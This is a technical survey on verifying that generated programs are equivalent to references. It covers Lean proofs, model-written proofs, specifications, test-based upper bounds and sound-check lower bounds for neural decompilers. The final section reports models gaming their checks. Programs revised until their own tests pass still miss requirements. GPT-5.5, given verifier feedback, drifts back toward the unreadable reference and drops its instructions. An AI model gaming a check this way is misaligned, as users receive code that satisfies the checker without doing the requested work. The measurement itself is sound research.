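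The checker only decides whether a given text is a valid proof, so the undecidability of program equivalence is no obstacle. The method is incomplete because the search for a proof can fail, and a failed search does not establish whether the programs are equivalent. Even equivalent programs sometimes have no proof, because no sound method can confirm every equivalent pair.

### What the guarantee rests on

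Soundness depends on Lean's kernel being correct and on the proof having no gaps. Amrollahi and colleagues describe errors in the kernel as rare. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing step, so a careful evaluator has to look for it. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) describes such a check in a different setting, where Claude Opus 5.5 agents proved pairs of mathematical statements equivalent. A proof counted only if it had no `sorry`, used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and used the assumption in each direction. Without the last rule, an agent could prove any two true statements equivalent by proving each one separately.

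The larger risk is the formal model of the programming language. A proof about C code is a proof about a mathematical description of C. If that description gives integers unlimited size, the kernel will rightly accept a proof that the faulty variant C is equivalent to R. To catch the error, the model must include wrap-around, and a model for real C code also needs pointers and undefined behaviour. Writing such a model is a lot of work, but the effort required is falling. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents ported the verified compiler CompCert to Lean in six weeks.

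*Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) includes 5,909 lines of Lean, but its guarantees still depend partly on tests. Its proofs assume that the real virtual machine loads a program the way the model does, and that what a player observes depends only on the part of the machine's state that the model includes. Tests comparing the model with the machine support both assumptions, but neither is proved. The checker that the developers deployed is also a separate Python program, and only its construction and testing connect it to the version they proved sound.

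### Proving R equivalent to B

R uses a loop and B uses a formula, so both a dependency-graph match and Faultless reject B. A proof can instead show that both functions return the same mathematical quantity, without any matching.

Let p be the input, and let T(n) = n(n+1)/2, computed on whole numbers of any size. The proof uses R's loop invariant from the previous section, restated for 32-bit arithmetic:

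$$s \equiv T(p) - T(n) \pmod{2^{32}}.$$

The symbol ≡ means that the two sides leave the same remainder after division by 2³², which is all that 32-bit addition preserves. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Before the loop, s = 0 and n = p, so both sides are 0.
2. Suppose the invariant holds and n > 0. The loop adds n to s and lowers n by 1. Since T(n) − T(n − 1) = n, the right-hand side also grows by n, so the invariant still holds.
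3. The loop ends when n = 0. Then T(n) = 0, so s is the remainder of T(p).
4. The loop does end, because n starts as a whole number and falls by 1 each time without passing 0.
5. If p is even, write p = 2k. B returns the remainder of k(2k + 1), which is T(p).
6. If p is odd, write p = 2k + 1. B returns the remainder of (2k + 1)(k + 1), which is again T(p).

Both functions therefore stop and return the same number for every input. Only finding the invariant takes ingenuity. Once someone has supplied it, a machine can check the remaining algebra.

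The same argument fails for C. It requires halving a product after it wraps to give the same result as halving it before it wraps, which is false at p = 65,536.

A small slip in the invariant can also sink a proof of a true claim. A prover who wants to avoid division might write

$$2s \equiv p(p+1) - n(n+1) \pmod{2^{32}}.$$

This invariant also holds at every iteration, but at the end it gives only 2s ≡ p(p+1). Doubling a 32-bit number discards its highest bit, so both the correct value of s and the value with the opposite highest bit satisfy this congruence. The checker therefore rejects the final step, and the prover has to find a stronger invariant.

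### Proofs written by language models

Wang and colleagues, whose Mandelbrot example showed that equivalent programs can differ at intermediate points, published an experiment in November 2026 on whether language models can write machine-checkable equivalence proofs. The model must split both programs into fragments and state how the two programs' variables are related before and after each pair of fragments. A checker then tests each claim and whether the claims fit together.

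The Mandelbrot programs show why writing a checkable proof is harder than giving the right answer. Asked in plain language, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly called them equivalent, but it explained this by saying that x and y agree in both programs at the start of every pass through the outer loop, which is false between pixels. A valid invariant needs three cases: both programs are at zero before the first pixel, only the original has reset its variables between pixels, and the variables agree after the last pixel. Opus supplied this invariant when it had to write a checkable proof.

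The experiment used 100 pairs of programs in each of two small languages that Wang and colleagues designed. One replaces the usual operators with unfamiliar symbols, and the other also reverses the conditions of `if` statements and loops. The languages have integers, branches and loops, but no arrays, pointers or function calls. Each pair has 25 to 86 statements in total, with a median of 42, and the two programs in every pair are equivalent.

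| Model | Accepted at first attempt | Accepted with feedback | Code left to the solver in first-attempt proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | over 97% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.5% | 97.5% | 29.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 53% | 79.5% | 77.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.5% | 73.5% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 40% | about 50% | 94.1% |
| All five | 56.4% | 79.7% | |

With feedback, the system sent malformed proofs back for correction, set unproved claims as separate goals, and allowed up to two revisions of the whole proof. Much of Opus's improvement probably came from fixing the format, since 58 of its 200 first answers were malformed. A low first-attempt success rate can therefore reflect trouble with notation as well as reasoning.

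As the last column shows, accepted proofs differ in how much the model itself derived. A model may leave a claim as an assumption, which an SMT solver then checks. In 38 of Luna's 81 accepted first attempts, the model derived nothing and left the whole proof to the solver. On the 146 tasks that both Sol and Luna eventually passed, Sol wrote 93 proofs without assumptions and Luna wrote two.

Relying on the solver also weakens the guarantee. Its main checks used 16-bit numbers and unrolled each loop 10 to 80 times, so, like Alive2, they could miss errors that appear only with larger numbers or more iterations. Wang and colleagues had also kept only pairs that the solver could validate, so their acceptance rates are weak evidence about pairs that a solver cannot validate, for which a written proof would be most useful.

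Wang and colleagues made pairs harder by inserting up to two extra computations, each written simply in one program and in a more involved way in the other. Even with feedback, GLM's acceptance rate fell from 92.9% with no insertions to 60.3% with two. Luna's first-attempt acceptance rate rose from 28.6% to 50%, but the rise came from proofs that left everything to the solver. In 20 of its 29 accepted proofs with two insertions, Luna had derived nothing. Among Sol's accepted first attempts, 60 of 68 were free of assumptions with no insertions, but only 16 of 53 were with two.

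Checked proofs can also serve as training data. In *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification*, Poon and Miceli Barone (2026) set two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model against each other. One copy, Alice, rewrites a program written in the functional language Haskell and must either prove the new version equivalent or supply an input on which the two differ. Liquid Haskell, a verifier for Haskell, checks the proofs, and running both programs checks the inputs. The other copy, Bob, sees only the two programs and judges whether they are equivalent. Haskell functions have no hidden state, which makes proofs much easier than in Python or C.

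Proofs were much harder to produce than counterexamples. Poon and Miceli Barone had to ask for an equivalent program 96% of the time to get a balanced training set, which implies that such a request yielded a usable example about one twenty-fourth as often as a request for a counterexample. They credit the proofs with most of the improvement in reasoning and say the counterexamples mainly added data.

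Bob's accuracy rose by up to 13.3 percentage points on parts of EquiBench, a benchmark of program pairs in languages other than Haskell, but only from 88.24% to 88.79% on unseen Haskell programs. Alice learned to write harder pairs, but after seven rounds an untrained Bob still got only about 12% of them wrong, up from 5%.

### Equivalence to a reference and agreement with a specification

Most work on verified code proves that a program meets a specification, not that it is equivalent to another program. A specification is a logical statement of what the output must satisfy, and more than one output may satisfy it. For example, a specification for the summing function could require that doubling the result gives n(n+1) in 32-bit arithmetic. R, A and B all satisfy it. So does C, because doubling discards the one bit that C gets wrong. A proof that C meets this specification would be valid,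 although C is not equivalent to R.

A specification can be too weak and accept wrong code, or too strong and reject correct code. Amrollahi and colleagues wrote a specification for SymPy's faulty derangement function that requires any rearrangement the function accepts to leave no element in place. This separates the faulty code from the fix, as they intended, but a function that rejects every rearrangement would also satisfy it.

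A reference program determines the right output for every allowed input, so nobody has to describe it. The candidate must reproduce any bug in the reference, which is correct for behaviour preservation but may not be what the user wants. Mistakes are still possible in choosing the allowed inputs and the observable behaviour. If the theorem covers only inputs below 65,536, C is provably equivalent to R. If the conditions on the input contradict each other, no input is allowed and every program is equivalent to every other.

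If a specification allows exactly one output for each input, proving that two programs satisfy it also proves that they are equivalent. The proof for R and B used T(p) this way. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to testing specifications, using a measure called the equivalence score. It uses Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that code meets its specification. The score also requires a proof that the specification permits only what the code does.

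Suppose the specification for the larger of a and b requires only that the result be at least a. Correct code satisfies it, so the usual check succeeds. The reverse check requires every number that is at least a to equal the code's output. This check fails, so the pair of code and specification gets no score.

Applied to older benchmarks, the equivalence score exposed faults in many specifications that experts had written and labelled correct. An earlier review had found errors in five of 50 verified programs, and the score led Zeng and colleagues to nine more. One specification for an array function did not require the array to keep its length. They could repair only eight of the 14 faulty examples. Across three older benchmarks, 76%, 61% and 43% of the examples received the score. Not all the others are faulty, because Dafny's verifier can also fail to find a proof that exists.

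Language models from 2025 did badly when they had to write both the code and the specification. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 75.81% of an older set of simple problems but none of a newer set, even with four attempts at each problem. The newer problems are still single exercises, but their code has an average of 5.63 independent paths, compared with 2.44 for an older set. GPT-5 had the highest rate of matching code and specification, 2.65%, and often achieved a match by simplifying the problem.

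That loophole exists because the same model writes both the code and its specification. A function that always returns 0 satisfies the specification "the result is 0". Zeng and colleagues therefore translate the specification back into English and have a language model compare it with the original request, but this step carries no guarantee. Comparing the code with a fixed reference closes the loophole because the model that wrote the code cannot change the reference.

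Amrollahi and colleagues measured how often models could prove their own code correct against a specification fixed in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 wrote Lean functions for two benchmarks, Verina (189 tasks) and VeriBench (153 tasks). If a function passed its unit tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove that the function met the specification and then up to 50 to prove that it did not.

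| Benchmark and model | Passed the tests | Proved correct | Proved wrong | No proof either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verina, Claude Opus 4.6 | 142 | 29 | 0 | 113 |
| Verina, GPT-5.1 | 136 | 35 | 0 | 101 |
| VeriBench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 60 | 1 | 0 | 59 |
| VeriBench, GPT-5.1 | 44 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

The models proved 20% and 26% of the functions that passed the tests on Verina, and about 2% on VeriBench. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the unproved functions are probably correct. The table therefore measures how incomplete proof search was with these models, and newer models may well do better. It does not show that the tests accepted wrong code.

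They also wrote Lean specifications, with a median length of 28 lines, for six real bugs from SWE-bench. Lean confirmed in each case that the fixed code satisfied the specification and the original did not. But the proofs concern short Lean versions of Python functions, and the six came from about twenty attempts. Some of the other attempts relied on simplifications that did not hold in the surrounding project.

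### Verdicts without a proof

Asking a language model whether two programs are equivalent is much easier than producing a machine-checked proof, but this method is neither sound nor complete, and its error rates depend heavily on the kind of program.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EquiBench*, tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent, in Python, C, x86-64 assembly and CUDA, a language for graphics processors. Average program length ranged from 14 lines for assembly to 541 for C. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with 78.0% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. On the CUDA pairs it recognised only 27.5% of the equivalent programs but 90.5% of the non-equivalent ones, so it tended to reject programs that looked very different. It could also miss a small but serious change, and still judged two programs equivalent after Li and colleagues deleted one of the calls that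 make parallel threads wait for each other.

Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, include newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 nano, in results on their benchmark, CETBench. They took Python solutions to easy programming-contest problems and applied up to five small edits, such as renaming a variable or swapping the branches of an `if` statement. Some edits preserve behaviour and others break it.

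| Pair | Correct verdict | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same program, harmless edits | equivalent | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| the same program, at least one breaking edit | not equivalent | 93.0% | 90.5% |
| two different correct solutions, harmless edits | equivalent | 54.8% | 70.7% |
| two different correct solutions, at least one breaking edit | not equivalent | 92.6% | 78.4% |
| a correct and an incorrect solution, harmless edits | not equivalent | 88.2% | 89.8% |

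GPT-5.1 was right 83.9% of the time and GPT-5 nano 88.5% when equivalent and non-equivalent pairs were weighted equally. GPT-5.1 rejected almost half of the equivalent pairs that used different solutions and accepted 7% of the programs broken by an edit. A dependency-graph match would also reject most pairs of different solutions, but it would not accept a program with a reversed condition.

Newer models do better on the pairs that Wang and colleagues used. The five models were right 90.6% of the time when asked for a plain verdict, and GPT-6.1 Sol was right every time. But all those pairs were equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would also have scored 100%. The same experiment offers some evidence on false accepts, because the models also judged individual claims from their own proofs. They agreed with the solver on 98.82% of these claims but accepted 27 of the 411 that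 the solver had refuted.

The accuracy figures for CETBench also depend on unit tests. Oza and colleagues classed an edit as harmless if the edited program still passed every test for its problem. Some pairs labelled equivalent may therefore differ on an untested input, and a model that correctly classified such a pair as not equivalent would be marked wrong.

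## The two rates as upper and lower bounds

Neither a test suite nor a sound check gives the share of generated programs that are equivalent to their references, but the two rates enclose it. Suppose a model has written N programs, and θ is the unknown share of them that are equivalent. A sound check accepts only equivalent programs, so it accepts at most θN. A complete check accepts every equivalent program, so it accepts at least θN. If the sound check accepts a share L and the complete check a share U, then

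$$L \le \theta \le U.$$

For the three variants of the summing function R, the tests at 0, 1, 10 and 1,000 accept A, B and C, so the upper bound U is 3/3. The dependency-graph match accepts only A, so the lower bound L is 1/3. The true rate is 2/3, because A and B are equivalent to R and C is not.

Better checks lower U and raise L towards the true rate θ. C fails a test at 65,536, which lowers U to 2/3, and the proof that B is equivalent to R raises L to 2/3. Valid tests cannot lower U below θ, and valid proofs cannot raise L above it. An evaluator can also run several sound checks and count a program as proved if any of them accepts it.

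Running the tests and the equivalence check on the same programs can also expose faults in either. A program that a sound check accepts is equivalent to the original, so it must pass every test. If it fails one, either the check wrongly accepted the program or the test wrongly rejected it.

If either guarantee fails in a small share of cases, its bound shifts only slightly. If a share r of the equivalent programs fail the suite, the upper bound becomes U/(1 − r). With r at 5%, a pass rate of 54.4% means that at most 57.3% of the programs are equivalent. If a share e of the sound check's acceptances are wrong, the lower bound becomes (1 − e)L. If a guarantee fails in a large share of cases, the bound becomes useless, as would happen to U if evaluators kept ExeBench's faulty reference functions.

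### The bounds for three neural decompilers

In the final version of the Idioms study, published at the security conference NDSS in 2026, Dramko and colleagues call unit-test accuracy an upper bound on how often a decompiler preserves behaviour. For an approximate lower bound, they use dependency-based equivalence and also require matched variables to have the same types, which codealign does not check. This requirement rejects even a correct prediction if it declares one variable with a different type.

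| Model | Passes all tests | Dependency-based equivalence | With matching types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms | 54.4% | 33.7% | 23.9% |
| LLM4Decompile | 46.3% | 27.4% | 17.6% |
| Nova | 37.5% | 23.9% | 13.4% |

These figures are for unoptimised code from ExeBench. The Idioms model and LLM4Decompile rewrite the output of a conventional decompiler, while Nova works directly from assembly code. On these numbers, the Idioms model preserved behaviour for between 23.9% and 54.4% of the functions, or between 33.7% and 54.4% if the type mismatches are harmless.

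In the 2025 preprint, Dramko and colleagues gave lower figures for LLM4Decompile: 39.23% on the tests, 20.85% on dependency-based equivalence and 14.15% with type checks. Model size probably explains the difference. The instructions they published with their code use a 1.3-billion-parameter model for the separate LLM4Decompile baseline and a 6.7-billion-parameter model for the main comparison.

Those instructions also show how long the two bounds take to compute. The unit tests took about six hours per model, and all the other metrics together took a few minutes.

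A hash function from the published paper shows how a wrong program can fall between the bounds. The original contains this loop and returns the remainder of `h` after division by 131:

```c
while (*s++) h = h * 31 + *s;
```

Nova predicted this instead:

```c
while (*s) h = h * 31 + *s++;
```

The original moves to the next character before it reads one, so it skips the first character of the string, while Nova's version starts with the first. For "ab", the original returns 25 and Nova's version returns 92, but both return 0 for an empty string. Codealign rejects Nova's version, whereas a test suite rejects it only if some test uses a suitable non-empty string. Codealign would also reject a correct prediction that writes `x << 1` for `x * 2`, even though that prediction passes every valid test. The gap between the two rates can therefore include both incorrect and correct programs.

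The bounds are valid only if both rates cover the same functions, and it is unclear whether they do. According to the preprint, Dramko and colleagues excluded functions with faulty originals, about 16% of the real-code test set, from the test evaluations. The preprint does not mention excluding them from the graph comparison. The published paper lists the exclusion without limiting it to the tests, but its ExeBench figures for the Idioms model are the same as in the preprint.

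A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Out of every 100 functions, the decompilation scripts failed on about 16, and about 16 more had faulty originals. If the graph comparison covered the remaining 84 and the tests only 68, then 33.7% is about 28 functions. If all 28 are among the 68 with usable tests, L for those 68 is about 42%. If 16 of the 28 are not, L is about 18%. Both extremes are unlikely, and in both L is below the pass rate of 54.4%.

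### Three checks on the same 881 functions

The evaluation of Faultless avoids this problem because Dramko and colleagues ran the unit tests, codealign and Faultless on the same predictions. They started with 1,741 ExeBench functions and removed those with faulty originals or C features that Faultless does not support, which left 881. The predictions came from the best-performing Idioms model, CodeGemma with 7 billion parameters. They also made Faultless require exact function names, as ExeBench's harness does.

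| Verdict | Tests pass | Tests fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codealign: equivalent | 367 | 1 | 368 |
| Codealign: not shown equivalent | 402 | 105 | 507 |
| Codealign: crash | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Faultless: equivalent | 525 | 6 | 531 |
| Faultless: not shown equivalent | 81 | 70 | 151 |
| Faultless: crash | 168 | 31 | 199 |
| All functions | 774 | 107 | 881 |

The tests accept 774 of the 881 functions, so U is 87.9%. Codealign accepts 368, so L is 41.8%. Faultless accepts 531, which raises L to 60.3% and narrows the gap between U and L from 46.1 to 27.6 percentage points. If the functions are a random sample from a larger set, sampling error adds two or three points at each end.

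These figures count a crash as a rejection, which is the right choice for a lower bound because a crash proves nothing. Dropping the crashes gives a different picture:

| Measure | Crashes count as rejections | Crashes dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by codealign | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| Accepted by Faultless | 60.3% | 77.9% |
| Agreement of codealign with the tests | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Agreement of Faultless with the tests | 71.1% | 87.2% |

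Codealign crashed only six times, so dropping the functions that crashed it hardly changes its figures. Faultless crashed 199 times, and dropping those functions raises its acceptance rate by more than 17 points, to 77.9%. That rate is a lower bound only for the 682 functions on which Faultless gave a verdict. Applying it to all 881 assumes that the predictions that crashed Faultless are as good as the others. They seem to be slightly worse, since 15.6% of them fail the tests, compared with 11.1% of the rest.

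The paper summarises each tool by how often it and the tests both accept or both reject a function, with crashes left out. This agreement is 53.9% for codealign and 87.2% for Faultless. It is a poor measure here because most predictions pass the tests. A tool that accepted everything would agree with the tests on 88.9% of the 682 functions counted, more than Faultless does. The bounds show the value of Faultless much better, because it raises the lower bound by proving 163 more predictions equivalent than codealign did.

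If both guarantees held perfectly, no function would be judged equivalent and still fail its tests. Codealign has one such function and Faultless has six. In one of Faultless's six cases the test was at fault, and the other five were real errors by Faultless. With the six cases corrected, the 881 functions fall into three groups:

| Group | Functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faultless proved them equivalent | 526 | 59.7% |
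| They passed the tests without a proof | 249 | 28.3% |
| A test refuted them | 106 | 12.0% |

This lowers L from 60.3% to 59.7% and raises U from 87.9% to 88.0%. The 526 could still include false accepts that also passed the tests.

### Estimating the disputed share

The programs between the bounds have passed every test, but the sound check has not accepted them. If q is the share of these disputed programs that are equivalent, then

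$$\theta = L + (U - L)\,q.$$

The formula is exact when both guarantees hold, because every equivalent program is then either proved or disputed. For A, B and C, the disputed programs are B and C. Only B of these two is equivalent, so q is 1/2 and θ is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

An evaluator can estimate q by drawing disputed programs at random and working out by hand whether each is equivalent. If 40 of 50 programs drawn from the 249 are equivalent, then q is about 0.8 and θ is about 59.7% + 28.3% × 0.8 = 82.3%, with a margin of error of about three points at 95% confidence. Drawing the 50 programs from all 881 would leave a margin of about ten points, because the checks had already settled the status of most of those programs.

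Sampling the 168 crashes and the 81 rejections separately would be better, because q could differ considerably between them. A rejection is weak evidence that a program is wrong, since Faultless tried to match it and failed, whereas many crashes come from gaps in the tool's handling of C. If an inspector cannot decide some cases, counting them first as equivalent and then as wrong gives a range for q.

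Dramko and colleagues inspected 30 rejected pairs by hand, but these can't be used to estimate q, because they came from a set in which every pair was equivalent except where the decompiler had made a mistake. They also report that most of the GPT-5.5 predictions they saw rejected were correct. This suggests that q is above one half, but they give no count, and those predictions had not been screened by tests.

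### The chance that a program which passed is correct

Someone who has one generated program in hand wants to know how likely it is to be right, given that it passed the tests. Let a be the share of non-equivalent programs that the suite accepts. If the suite is complete, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{equivalent}\mid\text{passes}) = \frac{\theta}{\theta + a(1-\theta)}.$$

The probability that a passing program is equivalent to the original depends on the model as well as on the test suite. Suppose a suite accepts 13% of wrong programs, roughly the figure that Allamanis and Yin's experiment on Python problems implied. If 90% of a model's programs are equivalent, a program that passes is equivalent 98.6% of the time. That falls to 88.5% if half of the model's programs are equivalent, and to 46.1% if 10% are.

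The denominator of the formula is U, the share of all programs that pass, so the chance is θ/U, which is at least L/U. For A, B and C, L/U is 1/3 and the true value is 2/3. For the 881 functions, the corrected counts give 526/775, so at least about 68% of the predictions that deserved to pass are equivalent. With Codealign alone, the lower bound would be only about 47%.

Without an estimate of q, the bounds reveal little about how well the suites catch wrong programs. The tests refuted 106 wrong programs. If all 249 disputed programs are equivalent, the suites missed no errors except any that Faultless also missed. If none are equivalent, the suites missed 249 out of 355 wrong programs, or 70%. If q is 0.8, they missed about 50 out of 156, or 32%, even though about 94% of the programs that passed would be correct.

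The same reasoning limits how many of Faultless's 526 proofs could be false accepts. The tests caught five. If suites miss 70% of wrong programs, and Faultless's errors are as easy to catch as others, Faultless made about 17 false accepts in all, and L would fall from 59.7% to about 58.4%. Its errors might be harder to catch than most, but nothing in the test failures suggests that they are common enough to change the conclusion on this dataset.

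### Functions without tests

An upper bound from tests says nothing about functions that have none. Only about 15.4% of ExeBench's functions have tests, and its developers drew the test set from those. Suppose 54.4% of the Idioms model's predictions passed for every function with tests. The other 84.6% of the benchmark could be anything from all wrong to all right, so the upper bound for the whole of ExeBench would be

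$$0.154 \times 54.4\% + 84.6\% = 93.0\%.$$

Functions with tests also tend to be simpler. Dramko and colleagues compared ExeBench's real-code test set with Realtype. The functions have almost the same average length, 13.9 lines in ExeBench and 14.2 in Realtype, but only 1.9% of the ExeBench functions use a programmer-defined structure or union, compared with 53.4% in Realtype. A model can therefore do well on ExeBench without being able to reconstruct such types.

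Realtype has no tests, so only the lower bound is available there, and it depends heavily on how the check treats names. When they trained CodeGemma on equally large training sets from the two sources, its rate of dependency-based equivalence was 31.3% on ExeBench and 18.1% on Realtype. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of reconstructing user-defined types. However, under a relaxed check that lets a prediction consistently rename functions and structure fields, the rates were 31.7% and 28.5%. Most of the drop therefore comes from names, which usually do not affect behaviour. The relaxed check does not give a strict lower bound, because it does not establish that the renamed fields are at the right places in memory.

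Filtering within a benchmark can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. In the Idioms experiments, the bounds for the CodeGemma model on ExeBench were 33.7% and 54.4%. On the 881 functions in the Faultless experiment, the bounds for the same model were 59.7% and 88.0%. The ranges do not overlap, but both can be right because they describe different sets of functions. The functions that the filters removed must have passed their tests far less often. The higher range describes the model's performance on code that Faultless can analyse, not on ExeBench as a whole.

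Where tests do not exist, an evaluator can sometimes find a better lower bound by comparing the predictions with a different reference. Dramko and colleagues used Faultless to compare GPT-5.5's predictions for unoptimised Realtype functions with the original source, and Faultless accepted 56.5% of them. When they compared the predictions with the output of the conventional decompiler Hex-Rays, Faultless accepted 78.6%. If the Hex-Rays output is equivalent to the source, any prediction equivalent to that output is also equivalent to the source. Both figures are then lower bounds on the share of predictions equivalent to the source, and the higher one is more informative. This conclusion is weaker because Hex-Rays sometimes makes mistakes and both figures leave out the functions on which Faultless crashed.

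### Comparing two models

Bounds rank two models with certainty only if one model's lower bound is above the other's upper bound. No two of the three neural decompilers on ExeBench can be ranked this way. The Idioms model's lower bound of 33.7% is below even Nova's upper bound of 37.5%. The Idioms model's advantage over LLM4Decompile could be anything from −12.6 points (33.7 − 46.3) to +27.0 points (54.4 − 27.4).

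By the formula for θ, if q is the same for both models, the Idioms model leads LLM4Decompile by 6.3 + 1.8q points, which is positive for every q. LLM4Decompile could be better only if its disputed programs were correct much more often than the Idioms model's. For example, if 90% of LLM4Decompile's disputed programs were correct, fewer than 52% of the Idioms model's would have to be. That is possible, since models may differ in how often they write correct code in an unusual form. The evidence that the Idioms model is better on this test set is good, although the bounds alone do not prove it.

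Close comparisons are less secure. In the preprint, Dramko and colleagues also trained CodeLlama, with 7 billion parameters, and the small version of LLM4Decompile on ExeBench:

| Model after training | Passes all tests | Dependency-based equivalence | With matching types |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 48.35% | 32.72% | 22.22% |
| LLM4Decompile, small version | 49.11% | 31.87% | 23.29% |

The small LLM4Decompile model scores higher on the tests, CodeLlama scores higher on the graph match, and adding the type requirement puts LLM4Decompile ahead again. If q is the same for both models, CodeLlama is better when q is below about 0.53 and worse when it is above. The differences are about one point or less, so chance could explain them all.

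Two lower bounds can also give different rankings. On optimised code, Dramko and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the target function either alone or with its neighbours in the program. Adding the neighbours raised the share of predictions that Faultless matched with the original source from 46.2% to 48.7%, but lowered the share it matched with the decompiled code from 74.1% to 72.8%. A prompt can change how closely the model follows one reference or the other without changing how often it is right. Dramko and colleagues conclude that the neighbours do not help GPT-5.5's scores, which is consistent with these numbers, but the neighbours could have raised or lowered the true share of correct predictions.

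## What happens when models are optimised against each check

A developer can show a model its failed tests and ask for a new version, or a laboratory can train a model on programs that a check has accepted. In both cases the model produces more of whatever the check accepts, including programs it accepts wrongly.

Suppose a model rewrites the summing function R and earns a point for every program that passes the tests at 0, 1, 10 and 1,000. Like any unsound check, these tests reward wrong code that passes them, so the faulty variant C earns as much as A and B and nothing in the reward discourages it. If a dependency-graph match awards the points instead, only A earns one, and the model learns to avoid the correct B as well as C. With an incomplete check like this, the model's safest strategy is to copy the reference and change as little as possible.

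### Revising code until its tests pass

Researchers in automatic program repair use the term "overfitting patch" for a fix that passes every available test but is still wrong. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) traces the term to Smith and colleagues. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) warn in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* that the problem gets worse when a model writes its own tests from a bug report and then revises its code to pass them.

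Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Passing Tests, Missing Semantics*, measured how far revision can raise a pass rate without producing the intended result. They turned 30 queries from TPC-DS, a standard database benchmark, into written task descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a plan, a program to transform tables of data, and tests for the program from each description. In one condition, the model then saw its failed tests and could revise the program up to twice. In another, it listed the requirements in the description, looked for gaps in the plan, program and tests, and could revise all three.

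| Condition | Passed its own tests | Matched the reference | Average share of requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 22 of 30 | 0 | 76.7% |
| Test-guided revision | 29 of 30 | 0 | 79.1% |
| Plan-guided revision | 30 of 30 | 0 | 81.0% |

The reference was the output of the original SQL query on the same database. To match it, a program had to produce the same rows, in any order, with the same column names, types and column order. The descriptions did not state all of these requirements. In one task the reference column was called `sum(sales)` and the model's `total_sales`, also a legitimate name. For 18 of the 30 plan-guided programs, the main visible mismatch was a column name or a number's precision, which the description left open.

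So a score of zero is too harsh, but that doesn't mean the programs were right. After Liu and colleagues renamed the columns, converted the numbers to a common type and sorted the rows, 27 of the 30 outputs still differed from the reference. Only two programs had column names as their sole error. In 11 cases the main mismatch concerned something the model could have inferred from the description. Two of the references are doubtful because rerunning the SQL did not reproduce them, but the original score is still zero on the other 28 tasks.

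When Liu and colleagues repeated ten tasks, one program read the wrong price column and inflated monthly sales about 50-fold, but still passed all 16 of its tests. Another program also used the wrong price column, but its tests ran on invented data in which both columns gave the same ratios.

The experiment shows that eight more tasks can pass their tests with little improvement in the share of requirements met, which rose on only three tasks with plan-guided revision and one with test-guided revision. It cannot show that revision made the code worse, because no program matched the reference even before revision. The study used one model and one main run per task, and the number of calls the model could make differed between conditions. In neural decompilation, a model's misreading cannot get into the tests, because the expected outputs come from the original function.

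### Revising code until an equivalence check accepts it

Dramko and colleagues tried the same kind of revision with Faultless. GPT-5.5 rewrote Hex-Rays output as readable C. Whenever Faultless could not show that the rewrite was equivalent to the Hex-Rays output, the model received the reason and tried again, up to three times. They also compared the final code with the original source, which the model never saw.

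| Code | Accepted against the decompiled code | Accepted against the original source |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised (O0), no feedback | 73.5% | 55.9% |
| Unoptimised (O0), with feedback | 92.1% | 58.2% |
| Optimised (O2), no feedback | 78.1% | 48.3% |
| Optimised (O2), with feedback | 92.4% | 48.0% |

In both O2 runs, the prompt also included an instruction to keep the loops of the decompiled code. The figures exclude functions on which Faultless crashed.

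Some of the feedback corrected real mistakes. One function looks up an item in a hash table and finishes by calling a helper, `gap_get`, that fetches the entry after some extra checks. GPT-5.5 first replaced the call with a plain array access. Faultless reported the missing call, and the model put it back under a name of its own:

```c
return table->entries[index];                        // before
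return hash_table_get_entry(table->entries, index);  // after
```

But the model often overreacted. It turned readable field accesses such as `root->left` back into `*(long *)(a1 + 8)`, and sometimes restored the decompiler's meaningless names. In extreme cases, the new version was almost identical to the decompiled code. One round of feedback could be enough to make the model disregard its original instructions. The model was imitating the reference, which here was the unreadable code the user wanted to replace, so returning the Hex-Rays output unchanged would be useless but get a nearly perfect score.

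It is unknown how much of the 18.6-point rise at O0 came from corrected errors, but most of the rejected predictions seem to have been correct already. If 80% of the 26.5% rejected without feedback were correct, fixing errors could account for at most about five points of the rise. The rest would be correct code rewritten into a form that Faultless could verify. The analyst still gains a proof, though the code becomes somewhat less readable. Dramko and colleagues suggest combining Faultless with measures of code quality and using the combination as a training reward, but they did not train a model this way.

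### Trusting one program and ranking models

For an analyst who relies on a single decompiled function, a false accept usually does much more harm than a false reject. In the earlier example of 881 predictions, about 6.5% of those that passed the tests would be wrong if 80% of the disputed ones were correct. If reading a function by hand takes ten minutes and always reveals an error, skipping that step saves time on average only when a wrong function wastes less than about two and a half hours, which is an optimistic assumption for malware analysis. A false reject wastes only the ten minutes. Dramko and colleagues designed Faultless to be sound for this reason.

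Ranking models is different, because errors that affect all models equally do little harm. Let $r$ be the share of equivalent programs that a check rejects and $a$ the share of wrong programs that it accepts. If a share θ of a model's programs are equivalent, the check accepts

$$\theta(1-r) + (1-\theta)a = a + J\theta, \qquad J = 1 - r - a.$$

If $r$ and $a$ are the same for two models and $J$ is positive, the better model always scores higher, and the errors only shrink its lead. Neither kind of error is worse in itself, but the ranking can be wrong when $r$ or $a$ differs between the models.

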